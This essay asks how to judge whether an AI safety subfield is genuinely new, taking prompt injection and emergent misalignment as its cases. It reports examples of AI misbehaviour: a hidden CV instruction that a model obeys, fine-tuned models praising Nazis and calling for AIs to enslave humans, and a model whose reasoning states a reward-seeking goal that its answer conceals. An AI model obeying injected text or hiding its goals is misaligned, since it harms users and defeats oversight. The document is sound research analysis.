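# How to judge whether an AI safety subfield is genuinely new

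## What a research subfield is and what calling one new can mean

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers regularly disagree about whether a named area within the field is a new line of work or an older one under a new label. Settling such a disagreement requires knowing roughly how developers build the systems in question and taking some care with the words "subfield" and "new", which people use loosely.

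### What AI safety research studies

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts AI safety research into three groups. The first involves no experiments and includes taxonomies of harm, arguments about whether very capable systems would pursue goals at odds with human interests, and governance proposals. The second studies how existing systems behave. Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, pose as malicious users to provoke harmful output (red-teaming), or examine the computation inside a model and not only its answers (interpretability). The third aims to change the systems, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or by finding ways to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor.

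Researchers disagree even about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They also show that many people in the field use a narrower definition centred on catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves research on bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin. Someone who uses the narrower definition may think a problem is new when privacy researchers have studied it for years.

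### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training, pretraining, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world but has not been trained specifically to answer requests.

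Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to improve it for some purpose. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or on good answers to users' questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after that. Reinforcement learning means training by reward and penalty, and in RLHF the reward is supposed to reflect what people like. Asking a person to score every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to do the scoring. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt x and pick the better one, y, over the worse one, y′. Developers then train the reward model so that its score for y, r(x, y), is higher than its score for y′, r(x, y′). Finally, they adjust the language model itself so that its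 answers score highly. They can repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini justify this effort on the grounds that, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward model as a statistical estimate of a hidden preference function, inferred from noisy judgements by people who may disagree. The training target is therefore an estimate of what people prefer, which can differ from both their actual preferences and the truth.

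### What counts as a subfield

A subfield is a body of research with a shared problem, shared methods and people who build on each other's work. Scholars who study science tend to call this a specialty. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty* (Rons, 2017) draws on two kinds of definition, one based on a coherent set of research problems and the other on a network of people who attend the same conferences and cite each other's papers. A subfield needs both, so a problem that only one team works on is not yet a subfield, and neither is a conference whose speakers do unrelated work.

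A subfield is also much smaller than a discipline. In an encyclopedia entry on academic disciplines, Hammarfelt reserves the word "discipline" for units with university departments, degrees and control over jobs and journals, so the lack of a department is only weak evidence against calling something a subfield. The same entry reports an early estimate that a specialty has about 100 authors, and later estimates of 250 to 600. These figures vary a lot between sciences, but they suggest that a few hundred active researchers are plenty for a subfield.

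The word "new" can attach to four different things:

- A result is new if nobody had found it before. Most published papers contain one, and a new result needs no new subfield.
- A topic is new if nobody had posed the question before, however few people now work on it.
- A field is new if a community has recently formed around a problem, even an old problem.
- A name is new if the label is, whatever it covers.

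A red team that finds a previously unknown way to extract instructions for making a poison has a new result on an old topic. Psychology is a newer field that contains old topics. Hammarfelt recounts the historian Kurt Danziger's argument that the discipline took over areas such as personality and motivation, to which it had contributed little of importance. Joining these areas institutionally was much easier than joining them intellectually, so psychology became fragmented.

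Fields also form in more than one way. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) notes that new subfields often form first around a technique, as people discuss how best to use and improve it. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) emphasizes mergers, in which communities that used to rely on separate literatures begin to draw on a common one. If that is right, a field can be new even when everything it is made from is old. Tracing each idea to a predecessor would then show that the topics are old, but not whether a new community has formed around them.

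### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists who worked on mental tests faced the naming problem a century ago and developed terms for it. Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) describes two errors. The first is the "jingle" fallacy, which is treating different things as one because they share a name. Kelley took the term from a Professor Aikins, by way of the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Thorndike's example was the phrase "college student", which covers part-time and full-time students, first-years and graduates, and people in residence and on extension courses.

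Kelley coined the term "jangle fallacy" for the opposite error, treating one thing as two because it has two names. Kelley's example was "achievement" and "intelligence" as school tests measured them, and Kelley estimated that at least 90 per cent of one was the same in nature as the other. Even so, people commonly compared the two scores and read the difference as a fact about the child. Kelley thought most such differences untrustworthy. If a pupil's measured achievement was 40 per cent above the level expected for their mental age, even on the best tests available, the true excess was probably between 10 and 20 per cent.

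Kelley's argument applies to research subfields in two ways. First, overlap comes in degrees. Kelley granted that achievement and intelligence differ a little, and held that any claim about the difference must rest on the 10 per cent they do not share. Likewise, a claim that a subfield is new must rest on what earlier research lacked, however impressive the rest of the subfield is. Kelley's figure comes from school tests, and nobody has a comparable number for areas of research. Second, a real difference can be too small for the available instruments to detect.

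Both errors harm research. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who argued that jingle suggests agreements that do not exist and that jangle leads to redundant work, sometimes because people do not know their own field's history. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) describes both as a continuing obstacle to cumulative knowledge in psychology and proposes using language models to map which concepts overlap.

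Critics who call an area of AI safety "just old work under a new name" are accusing it of jangle, or relabelling, which means giving a line of research a new name without changing its problem or methods. Defenders often reply that the critics are making the opposite mistake, jingle, because the older work shares a word with theirs and little else. Either side can be right, and we can't tell which from the names alone.

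### What makes a technology count as emerging

Researchers who study innovation have a similar difficulty with the phrase "emerging technology". For *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), Rotolo, Hicks and Martin searched for publications with such phrases in the title and found 2,201, including 501 in the social sciences. Only 12 formed the core set of studies that helped define the term. The paper draws five attributes of emerging technologies from these studies.

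| Attribute | What it means | Core studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | The technology rests on a different basic principle, or serves a new use | 2 of 12 |
| Relatively fast growth | People, money or publications increase faster than for other technologies in the same domain | 3 of 12 |
| Coherence | A community and an identity form, separate from the parent technologies, and persist | 4 of 12 |
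| Prominent impact | The technology could considerably change one domain or the whole economy | 9 of 12 |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Outcomes are hard to predict, and groups disagree about what the technology is for | 7 of 12 |

The right-hand column shows that novelty, which most people would put first, appears in the fewest definitions and impact in the most. In much of this literature, "emerging" seems to have meant "likely to matter soon". People in AI safety can make the same mistake when they call an area new because it has become urgent.

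The attributes also peak at different times. Rotolo and colleagues sketch a pattern in which a technology starts with high novelty, slow growth and hardly any coherence. As a community forms and publications take off, the novelty declines, partly because rival technologies based on other principles appear. By the time an area has regular conferences and dedicated journals, it is probably past the emerging stage. Whether an area counts as new therefore depends on when one asks.

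A technology can be radically novel without being a new invention. Rotolo and colleagues use Adner and Levinthal's example of wireless communication, which began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. Engineers then used it to reach places that telegraph wires could not, such as lighthouses. Voice transmission followed, and then Wi-Fi. At each step the technology looked radically novel in its new domain, although its core had existed since the laboratory. The novelty came from the new niche, whose particular needs and resources led the technology to develop in directions it would not have taken in its original domain.

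This is the best general argument against dismissing a subfield because its techniques came from elsewhere. But almost any transfer of a method puts it in a new setting, so if every transfer counted, almost any subfield with a borrowed method would be new. Rotolo and colleagues guard against this by requiring radical novelty and judging it relative to a stated domain. For a research subfield, the equivalent is to say which needs of the new setting the older work did not have to meet.

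Whether a subfield seems new also depends on who is judging. An analyst may see a technology as exciting and about to have economic impact, while a scientist sees it as long past its exciting phase. They may agree on all the facts, because the analyst is comparing the technology with what is on the market and the scientist is comparing it with earlier laboratory work. A claim of newness is therefore incomplete without a stated comparison literature, the earlier research against which the subfield is judged.

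### Five tests of newness

Five tests can replace the single question of whether a subfield is new. Each measures the subfield against either the comparison literature or the state of things at a cutoff date. A subfield must have begun after that date to count as new.

- **Object test:** did the thing under study exist, and could anyone observe it, before the cutoff date?
- **Mechanism test:** does the failure have a cause that earlier accounts of failure do not cover?
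- **Method test:** does the research need techniques that the comparison literature lacked?
- **Practitioner test:** has a distinct group of researchers formed, with its own venues, training and citations?
- **Stakes test:** have the consequences of the failure become different in kind, or much larger?

The tests only partly match the five attributes. The practitioner test is close to coherence, since both concern whether a community has separated from its parents. Radical novelty corresponds to both the object and method tests, because Rotolo and colleagues allow novelty in what a technology does as well as in how it does it. Their "basic principle" differs from the mechanism test because it explains how a technology works, whereas the test concerns how a system goes wrong. The stakes test overlaps with prominent impact but is narrower, because impact includes benefits and can be large without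 being larger than before.

Two attributes, growth and uncertainty, have no test of their own. Growth is a poor sign that research is new, because an old line of work can double in size when its funding increases. Uncertainty affects how confident we should be in a verdict, especially one about stakes, because the harm in question may not have happened yet.

Hammarfelt's entry lists six marks of a discipline proposed by the scholar Armin Krishnan. They include an object of research, research methods and institutions, each of which has a counterpart in the tests. They also include specialised terminology, which has no counterpart because every relabelling would pass if new vocabulary counted.

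A verdict profile should list the five results separately rather than combine them into a single score. Early wireless telegraphy, for example, would have failed a method test because laboratories already had the technique, but it served a use that nobody had served before. Averaging those two results would hide what an optimist and a sceptic were arguing about.

### Who needs the judgement, and what an error costs

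Funders can mistake a relabelled area for a new one, or the reverse. If they make the first mistake, they pay for work that others have already done. An area's proponents may have a motive to encourage that mistake. Rotolo and colleagues point out that a government will fund nanotechnology only if it believes that nanotechnology is one field and not a miscellany of materials science, so the field's proponents have reason to claim more coherence than others see.

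The opposite error is to dismiss an unusual idea as a variation on a familiar one. A project at Linköping University traced 22 research areas in the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century. Attention, money and prestige went to areas where competition was already most intense, which suggests that academic science may overlook ideas far from its core. These findings are little direct evidence about AI grants today, but a funder who treats every proposal as old work would make the same bias worse.

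People choosing a research area mostly lose time if they misjudge whether it is new. A doctoral student who believes that a field began three years ago has no reason to read anything older, and may spend a year rediscovering earlier results. Wrongly dismissing the area means missing the period when its basic questions are still open.

Calling a subfield new also affects who is chosen to review its work. Rons observes that research managers typically seek advice from peers in the particular specialty, and that broad subject categories are too coarse to identify those peers. Theoretical and experimental particle physicists, for example, publish in much the same venues but differ strongly in other publication and citation habits. If an editor treats a relabelled area as new and picks reviewers only from inside it, those reviewers may not notice that a result repeats earlier work. If the editor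 instead treats a new area as part of an older field, reviewers from that field may apply standards that do not fit the problem.

The judgement also matters to anyone estimating how fast AI progress creates new research work. The obvious method is to count named subfields over time, but both naming errors distort the count. Suppose ten new names appear in a period and four of them are relabellings. The true number is six, so the count is too high by two thirds. If four of the remaining six names each cover two unrelated new problems, the true number is ten. The errors then cancel and the count is right, even though eight of the ten names misdescribe the work they cover.

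## Stating the claim: which subfield, since when, and compared with what

A claim such as "prompt injection is a new field" can't be checked because it leaves out the start date and the older research used for comparison. A checkable claim has the form "X became a subfield after date T, compared with literature L."

The first step is to write the claim in that form. The next steps are to define X, set T, decide how detailed the description of X should be, and search for L. It is best to take them in that order and write down each choice, because someone who has already read the older literature can easily adjust the definition or the date to get the verdict they want.

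A useful case is prompt injection, where a language model follows text as an instruction when it should only process it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, and the model follows it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications for the third year in a row.

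A first draft of the claim might be "Prompt injection became a subfield after the end of 2019, compared with earlier research on computer security," but each part needs revision.

### Define X and keep to the definition

The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 and has since defended a narrow definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes. On this definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins its developer's trusted text to untrusted text from someone else. Willison (2024) insisted that jailbreaking, in which people try to get round the model's safety training, is a separate problem. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* uses a broader definition that counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

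The NCSC has published both kinds of definition. Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (August 2023) applied the term to any input a user designs to make a model behave in an unintended way. David C's 2025 article restricts it to cases where developers mix their own instructions with untrusted content and then rely on a boundary between the two. Akamai, a cloud and security company, notes that OWASP's 2026 list widened its account of where such attacks can occur.

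A broad definition matches how many practitioners talk, so a search based on it will miss fewer papers. A narrow one picks out a single cause, so one can ask whether older failures had the same cause. The choice of definition can by itself decide whether the subfield counts as new. The related reading in Willison's original post includes *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which studied word sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction. This paper, which predates the cutoff, is arguably research on prompt injection under Martin R's definition but not under Willison's.

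The narrow definition is better for testing newness, but only if we use it throughout. A common mistake is to date a subfield by its narrow definition and then measure its size by the broad one. This can happen with any name that has rival definitions, such as "mechanistic interpretability".

### Set the cutoff date

T can be a fixed date, an event or a rolling window. A fixed date lets us compare many subfields on the same terms, though any choice of year is somewhat arbitrary. The end of 2019 suits AI safety fairly well because it falls just before GPT-3 (2020), the model in which people first found prompt injection. An event, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, suits a claim about causes, such as the claim that public chatbots created a subfield, but a writer can easily pick an event that favours one side. A rolling window, such as "the last five years", suits a funder looking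 for recent areas, but it makes a subfield stop being new merely because time passes.

We also need to say what has to happen after T. A problem has one date when someone first observed it, another when someone first described it publicly, and a third when a group first worked on it. For prompt injection these dates are close together:

- **Observed:** by May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives the company's own account of reporting the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same month.
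- **Described publicly:** September 2022. Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter, and Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem the next day.
- **Worked on by a group:** probably from 2023, when Kai Greshake and five colleagues published a paper on applications that read untrusted content. By 2026 there was plenty of work to review. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, compare their survey with eleven earlier ones, and nine of those cover prompt injection at least in part.

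All three dates fall after 2019. But if T is the release of ChatGPT, only the group work comes after it.

The dates can also be far apart. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described a security failure that had happened about eleven years earlier at a computing company. Dating the problem by its publication would place it about a decade late. For a claim about a subfield, the date when a group formed around the topic matters most, since a subfield needs people who build on each other's work. The other two dates show whether the topic is older than the community.

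### Set the level of detail

Almost any problem counts as new if we describe it precisely enough, even if a looser description would make it old. In computer security, we can gauge this precision with a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which MITRE, an American non-profit, arranges from abstract to specific. The entry *CWE-77* covers command injection, in which outside input changes a command that a program builds. MITRE classes this as an abstract weakness, largely independent of any technology. Beneath it are five more specific "base" entries, including one for operating-system commands and one for language-model prompts, *CWE-1427*, which MITRE added in November 2024.

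The table below describes prompt injection at four levels, with the end of 2019 as the cutoff. It refers to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a database command. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s.

| Description of the problem | A known early case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets a program to misuse access that it already has | Hardy's case, about 1977 | Old |
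| Outside input changes a command that a program builds | SQL injection, 1990s | Old |
| Outside text changes what a language model treats as its instructions | GPT-3, 2022 | New |
| Text in a calendar invitation changes what an office assistant does | After 2022 | New, and so are emails, web pages and every other kind of document |

The top row is too coarse to be useful. MITRE's *CWE-441* acknowledges that a program misusing its own access could be a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities that involve an active attacker, including SQL injection. At that level, security researchers have encountered almost no new problems in decades. The bottom row is too fine, because it creates a subfield for each file format.

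MITRE's base level is a sensible default. MITRE defines a base entry as one with enough detail to support specific methods of detection and prevention, and much of a security subfield's work is finding such methods. However, a separate catalogue entry doesn't prove that a separate research community exists.

We should describe older research at the same level of generality as the new subfield. Someone who says that prompt injection is "just command injection" should also accept that attacks on operating-system commands need no category of their own.

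### Search in the words that older fields used

A search for "prompt injection" will find almost nothing from before September 2022, because the name didn't exist. Nearly every subfield would look new if we searched only for its current name. It helps to describe the problem in a sentence with no AI terms, such as "a system treats a stranger's text as an order", and then ask who has worked on that.

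The people who found a problem often supply the first search term. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recalls that the team at Preamble originally called prompt injection "command injection". Other terms come from catalogues. Singh and colleagues matched OWASP's ten risks for language models to the nearest weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue, then used the matches to choose keywords for their literature search. They placed prompt injection in a category called "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks", so one search led them to two older literatures.

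The researchers found no equivalent entry in the catalogue for misinformation, which they attribute to what models generate rather than to a flaw in software. An empty result like this may only mean that the catalogue covers the wrong field. Research on propaganda or fraud would have been a better place to look.

Papers in the older field then supply more search terms. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* uses "capabilities", "access control" and "information flow integrity", none of which a newcomer to prompt injection would probably try.

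A search usually turns up more than one candidate for L. The analogy drawn by the problem's discoverers is easy to document and familiar to practitioners. But people tend to compare a new problem with whatever they already know, so comparing the subfield with at least two literatures is safer.

### Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

Willison compared the problem to SQL injection in the post that named it. In both cases a program joins its own instructions to text from outside, and some of that text is treated as an instruction. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the query first and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command. Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately too. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already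 did, and it was still vulnerable.

Two posts published on 16 September 2022 reached opposite conclusions about prompt injection without really disagreeing on the facts, since one described how the attack works and the other asked how to stop it. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) treated it as one more exploit in which a system mistakes data for instructions. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the equivalent of parameterised queries "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the language models of the time.

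David C's article for the NCSC gives the fullest account of how far the comparison holds. According to the article, prompt injection resembles SQL injection and several other well-known attacks, all of which let someone supply data that a system runs as an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, and the standard defence enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no built-in distinction to enforce. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or mark which text is data, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

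David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection, and calls the comparison dangerous because it can undermine the defences people choose. The argument concerns current models and might not apply to a different design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) supports it by citing measurements which show that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produces a usable separation between instructions and data in current models.

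The choice of comparison also affects practical advice. MITRE, which files prompt injection under command injection, recommends cleaning the user's input and rates this as highly effective. That rating seems right when the input should have a fixed form, such as an identification number, but much less convincing for a CV or an email, where an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

Prompt injection is an old kind of attack, similar to SQL injection, but the established remedy for SQL injection doesn't work against prompt injection. Researchers have to look for a different kind of defence, which is a fairly strong reason to call the subfield new.

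### Prompt injection compared with the confused deputy

The failure Hardy described involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

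Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its user and its own permissions, and couldn't keep them apart. Checking for forbidden file names wouldn't have solved the problem, since other files were also sensitive and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write debugging output using only the permission the user had supplied.

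An AI assistant that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's passwords is in much the same position as a confused deputy. David C prefers this comparison, and the NCSC's advice to limit what the system can do, using ordinary software outside the model, follows from it. The article endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This approach resembles Hardy's. Rajani and colleagues also formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

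Two differences remain. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Once Hardy's compiler had capabilities, it could use the right permission for each task, but a model can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source. The older problem also fits badly when there is hardly any authority to misuse, as when outside text diverts a translation tool that has no access to files or accounts.

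Whether prompt injection counts as new therefore depends on the comparison. It needs a different kind of defence from SQL injection, but much of that defence is decades old and was developed for the confused deputy problem. The only new part is securing a component that cannot keep its instructions separate from its data. This narrower claim is the better one to test because it still holds after the closer comparison.

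### Worksheet

Fill this in before applying any test. The right-hand column shows how it might look for prompt injection.

| Write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The definition of X, and one thing it excludes | A model follows untrusted text that an application has joined to trusted text; excludes jailbreaking |
| The cutoff date T, and the reason for it | End of 2019, just before GPT-3 |
| When someone first observed X, when someone first described it publicly, and when a group first worked on it | May 2022 at the latest; September 2022; about 2023 |
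| X in one sentence without AI terms | A system treats a stranger's text as an order |
| The level of detail, and an older problem at the same level | MITRE's base level; operating-system command injection |
| Search terms from before T | Command injection, confused deputy, capabilities, access control |
| At least two candidates for L, and the closest one | SQL injection and the confused deputy; the confused deputy is closer for assistants that can act |
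| The full claim | Research on securing systems whose language model cannot separate instructions from data became a subfield after 2019, compared with research on confused deputies |
| A change to any entry that would reverse the verdict | Defining X as any misuse of a program's existing access |

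## Testing for a new object of study and for a new failure mechanism

Once the claim is on paper, testing can begin. The object test and the mechanism test come first because they concern the problem itself.

### The object test

Objects that look new fall into three groups, which need different verdicts.

Some objects of study did not exist before the cutoff date. For example, nobody could study an assistant that reads its owner's email and acts on it until language models could follow written instructions. The test is whether the earliest system that had the object appeared after the cutoff date.

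Some objects of study existed before anyone could observe them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) may offer an example. It describes examining GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Older models may contain something similar that nobody had the tools to find at the time. Researchers can check this by examining a model such as GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI released in 2019. If a new tool finds the object in an old model, the object passes only because it has become observable, and the verdict profile should record that the tool is the real advance.

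The remaining objects fail the test because researchers had already studied them under other names. Searching in the vocabulary of older fields, as in the search for prompt injection, is how to find them.

### Example: a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that traces can be unfaithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a few solved examples, arranged so that the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

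Reasoning traces are recent. *Lie to Me* (2026), which measures faithfulness in reasoning models, credits chain-of-thought prompting to a 2022 paper. Models trained to reason at length before answering appeared about two years after that paper.

The question of whether an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning predates the end-of-2019 cutoff. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They warned against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper appeared a few months after the cutoff, but it reviewed a literature that already used the term "faithful."

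Even reasoning traces have a predecessor. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues (2018) trained models to explain in words whether one sentence follows from another. In one design, the model wrote the explanation, then chose its answer from the explanation alone. This work is evidence against the claim that written reasoning before an answer first appeared in 2022.

In Camburu's design, the answering component received only the explanation, so the answer had to depend on it. A current reasoning model, however, has both the question and its own trace when it answers, so the trace may make no difference. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studies this possibility under the name "epiphenomenal" chain of thought, meaning text that accompanies the answer without affecting it. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting traces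 short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed.

The object therefore counts as new only if it is described narrowly, as a trace that a general-purpose model writes and may or may not use. Researchers were already asking whether explanations are faithful, so that question is not new. People who announce the area as new and people who dismiss it as old can each be right about one part of it.

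### The objection that every new model is a new object

New weights alone should not make a model a new object of study. Developers release new models all the time, each with weights that no earlier model had, so every line of research on current models would pass the test, and passing would not help identify a new subfield.

The best reply is to require that the object behave in ways the old findings do not predict. One can test this by taking a finding from the comparison literature, working out what it implies for the new object, and checking whether that holds. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning implies that a convincing trace may leave out what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues found this, so in this respect traces behave like older explanations.

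A reasoning trace can look worse than the answer that follows it, whereas researchers studying explanations had mostly worried about text that looks better than the process behind it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026), the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes a model that the AI company Anthropic had trained in an experiment. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its trace that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then answered that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. Anyone who read the trace would have had a warning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies such divergence between traces and answers in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

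A numerical difference alone should not count as evidence of a new object of study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily eight open-weight models pick up broad misbehaviour from narrow training. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. That spread is large, but the same questions and scoring worked for all eight models, so there is no reason to treat them as eight separate objects of study.

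A drawback of this reply is that nobody can apply the test properly on the day a system appears, because nobody yet knows how it behaves. The verdict can also change. Evans notes that models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, which could make a finding about today's traces wrong for later models.

### The mechanism test

A failure mechanism is the causal path from training or use to the failure. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. A user may have tricked it with a clever prompt, its training data may have contained the bad advice, or training on something unrelated may have changed its behaviour broadly. A developer should respond differently to each of these mechanisms, even though the symptom is the same.

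Three checks help to decide whether a path is new:

- Did the earlier account predict the failure?
- Does it predict how the failure changes with the size of the model or with its training?
- Does the earlier remedy work?

Each check should make its comparison with a specific earlier account, the strongest one available. Almost any failure passes as new if we compare it with an account that nobody would have applied to it.

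### Example: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user who seems to be a beginner asks for simple code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. Some answers were normal, but others praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count.

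*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 pre-registered questions. The 6 per cent figure is the better guide to how broad the effect is, because the team chose the eight questions behind the 20 per cent figure that people usually quote.

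The comparison models make the experiment informative. Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from April 2025, summarised how they did on the eight questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 20% |
| Secure code | Practically none |
| Insecure code that the user requested, for instance for a security class | Practically none |
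| Examples of agreeing to harmful requests | Practically none |

The security-class data contained much the same code as the original data. The main difference was what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

### Did an earlier account predict it?

The closest earlier explanation is that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. Domingues and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which a little further training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. If so, the insecure-code model should do whatever a malicious user asks. Evans reported that it mostly refused such requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

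Another candidate is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns a new task. Evans thinks something like it plays a part, since nothing in the insecure-code data rewards the model for staying well behaved elsewhere. But forgetting alone would also affect a model trained on secure code, and that model stayed aligned. Reward hacking is an older mechanism in which a model scores well on a measured reward while missing what its designers wanted. It does not fit the original experiment either, because the model was copying examples and had no score to exploit.

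Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no earlier theory or conceptual argument that predicted the result. Before announcing it, his team also asked people to guess what such an experiment would find, without revealing that the answer was surprising, and they did not expect the result. Evans calls this a "little survey", so it shows little more than that the result was not common knowledge among the people asked.

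### What causes it

The leading explanation concerns personas, the characters that a language model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests asking what sort of character would give a particular response. Someone who slips security holes into a beginner's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious character, and the change shows on every subject. Supplying insecure code to a user who asked for it is no evidence of malice, which explains why the security-class data had so little effect.

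OpenAI's work on GPT-4o supports this explanation. The feature that responds to morally questionable characters became more active after training on incorrect answers. Raising its activity in the original model produced misaligned responses, and lowering it in the misaligned models reduced misbehaviour.

Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in internal activity gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per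 cent of the time.

These effects are strong, but they come from one model. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it is hard to say that the block prevented only the spread. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also failed to reproduce the original contrast. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

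Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the models' internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data. Prompts closer to that data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed the original models to act evil, the average correlation almost disappeared. If fine-tuning only switched on the same persona as the instruction, the two patterns should look alike.

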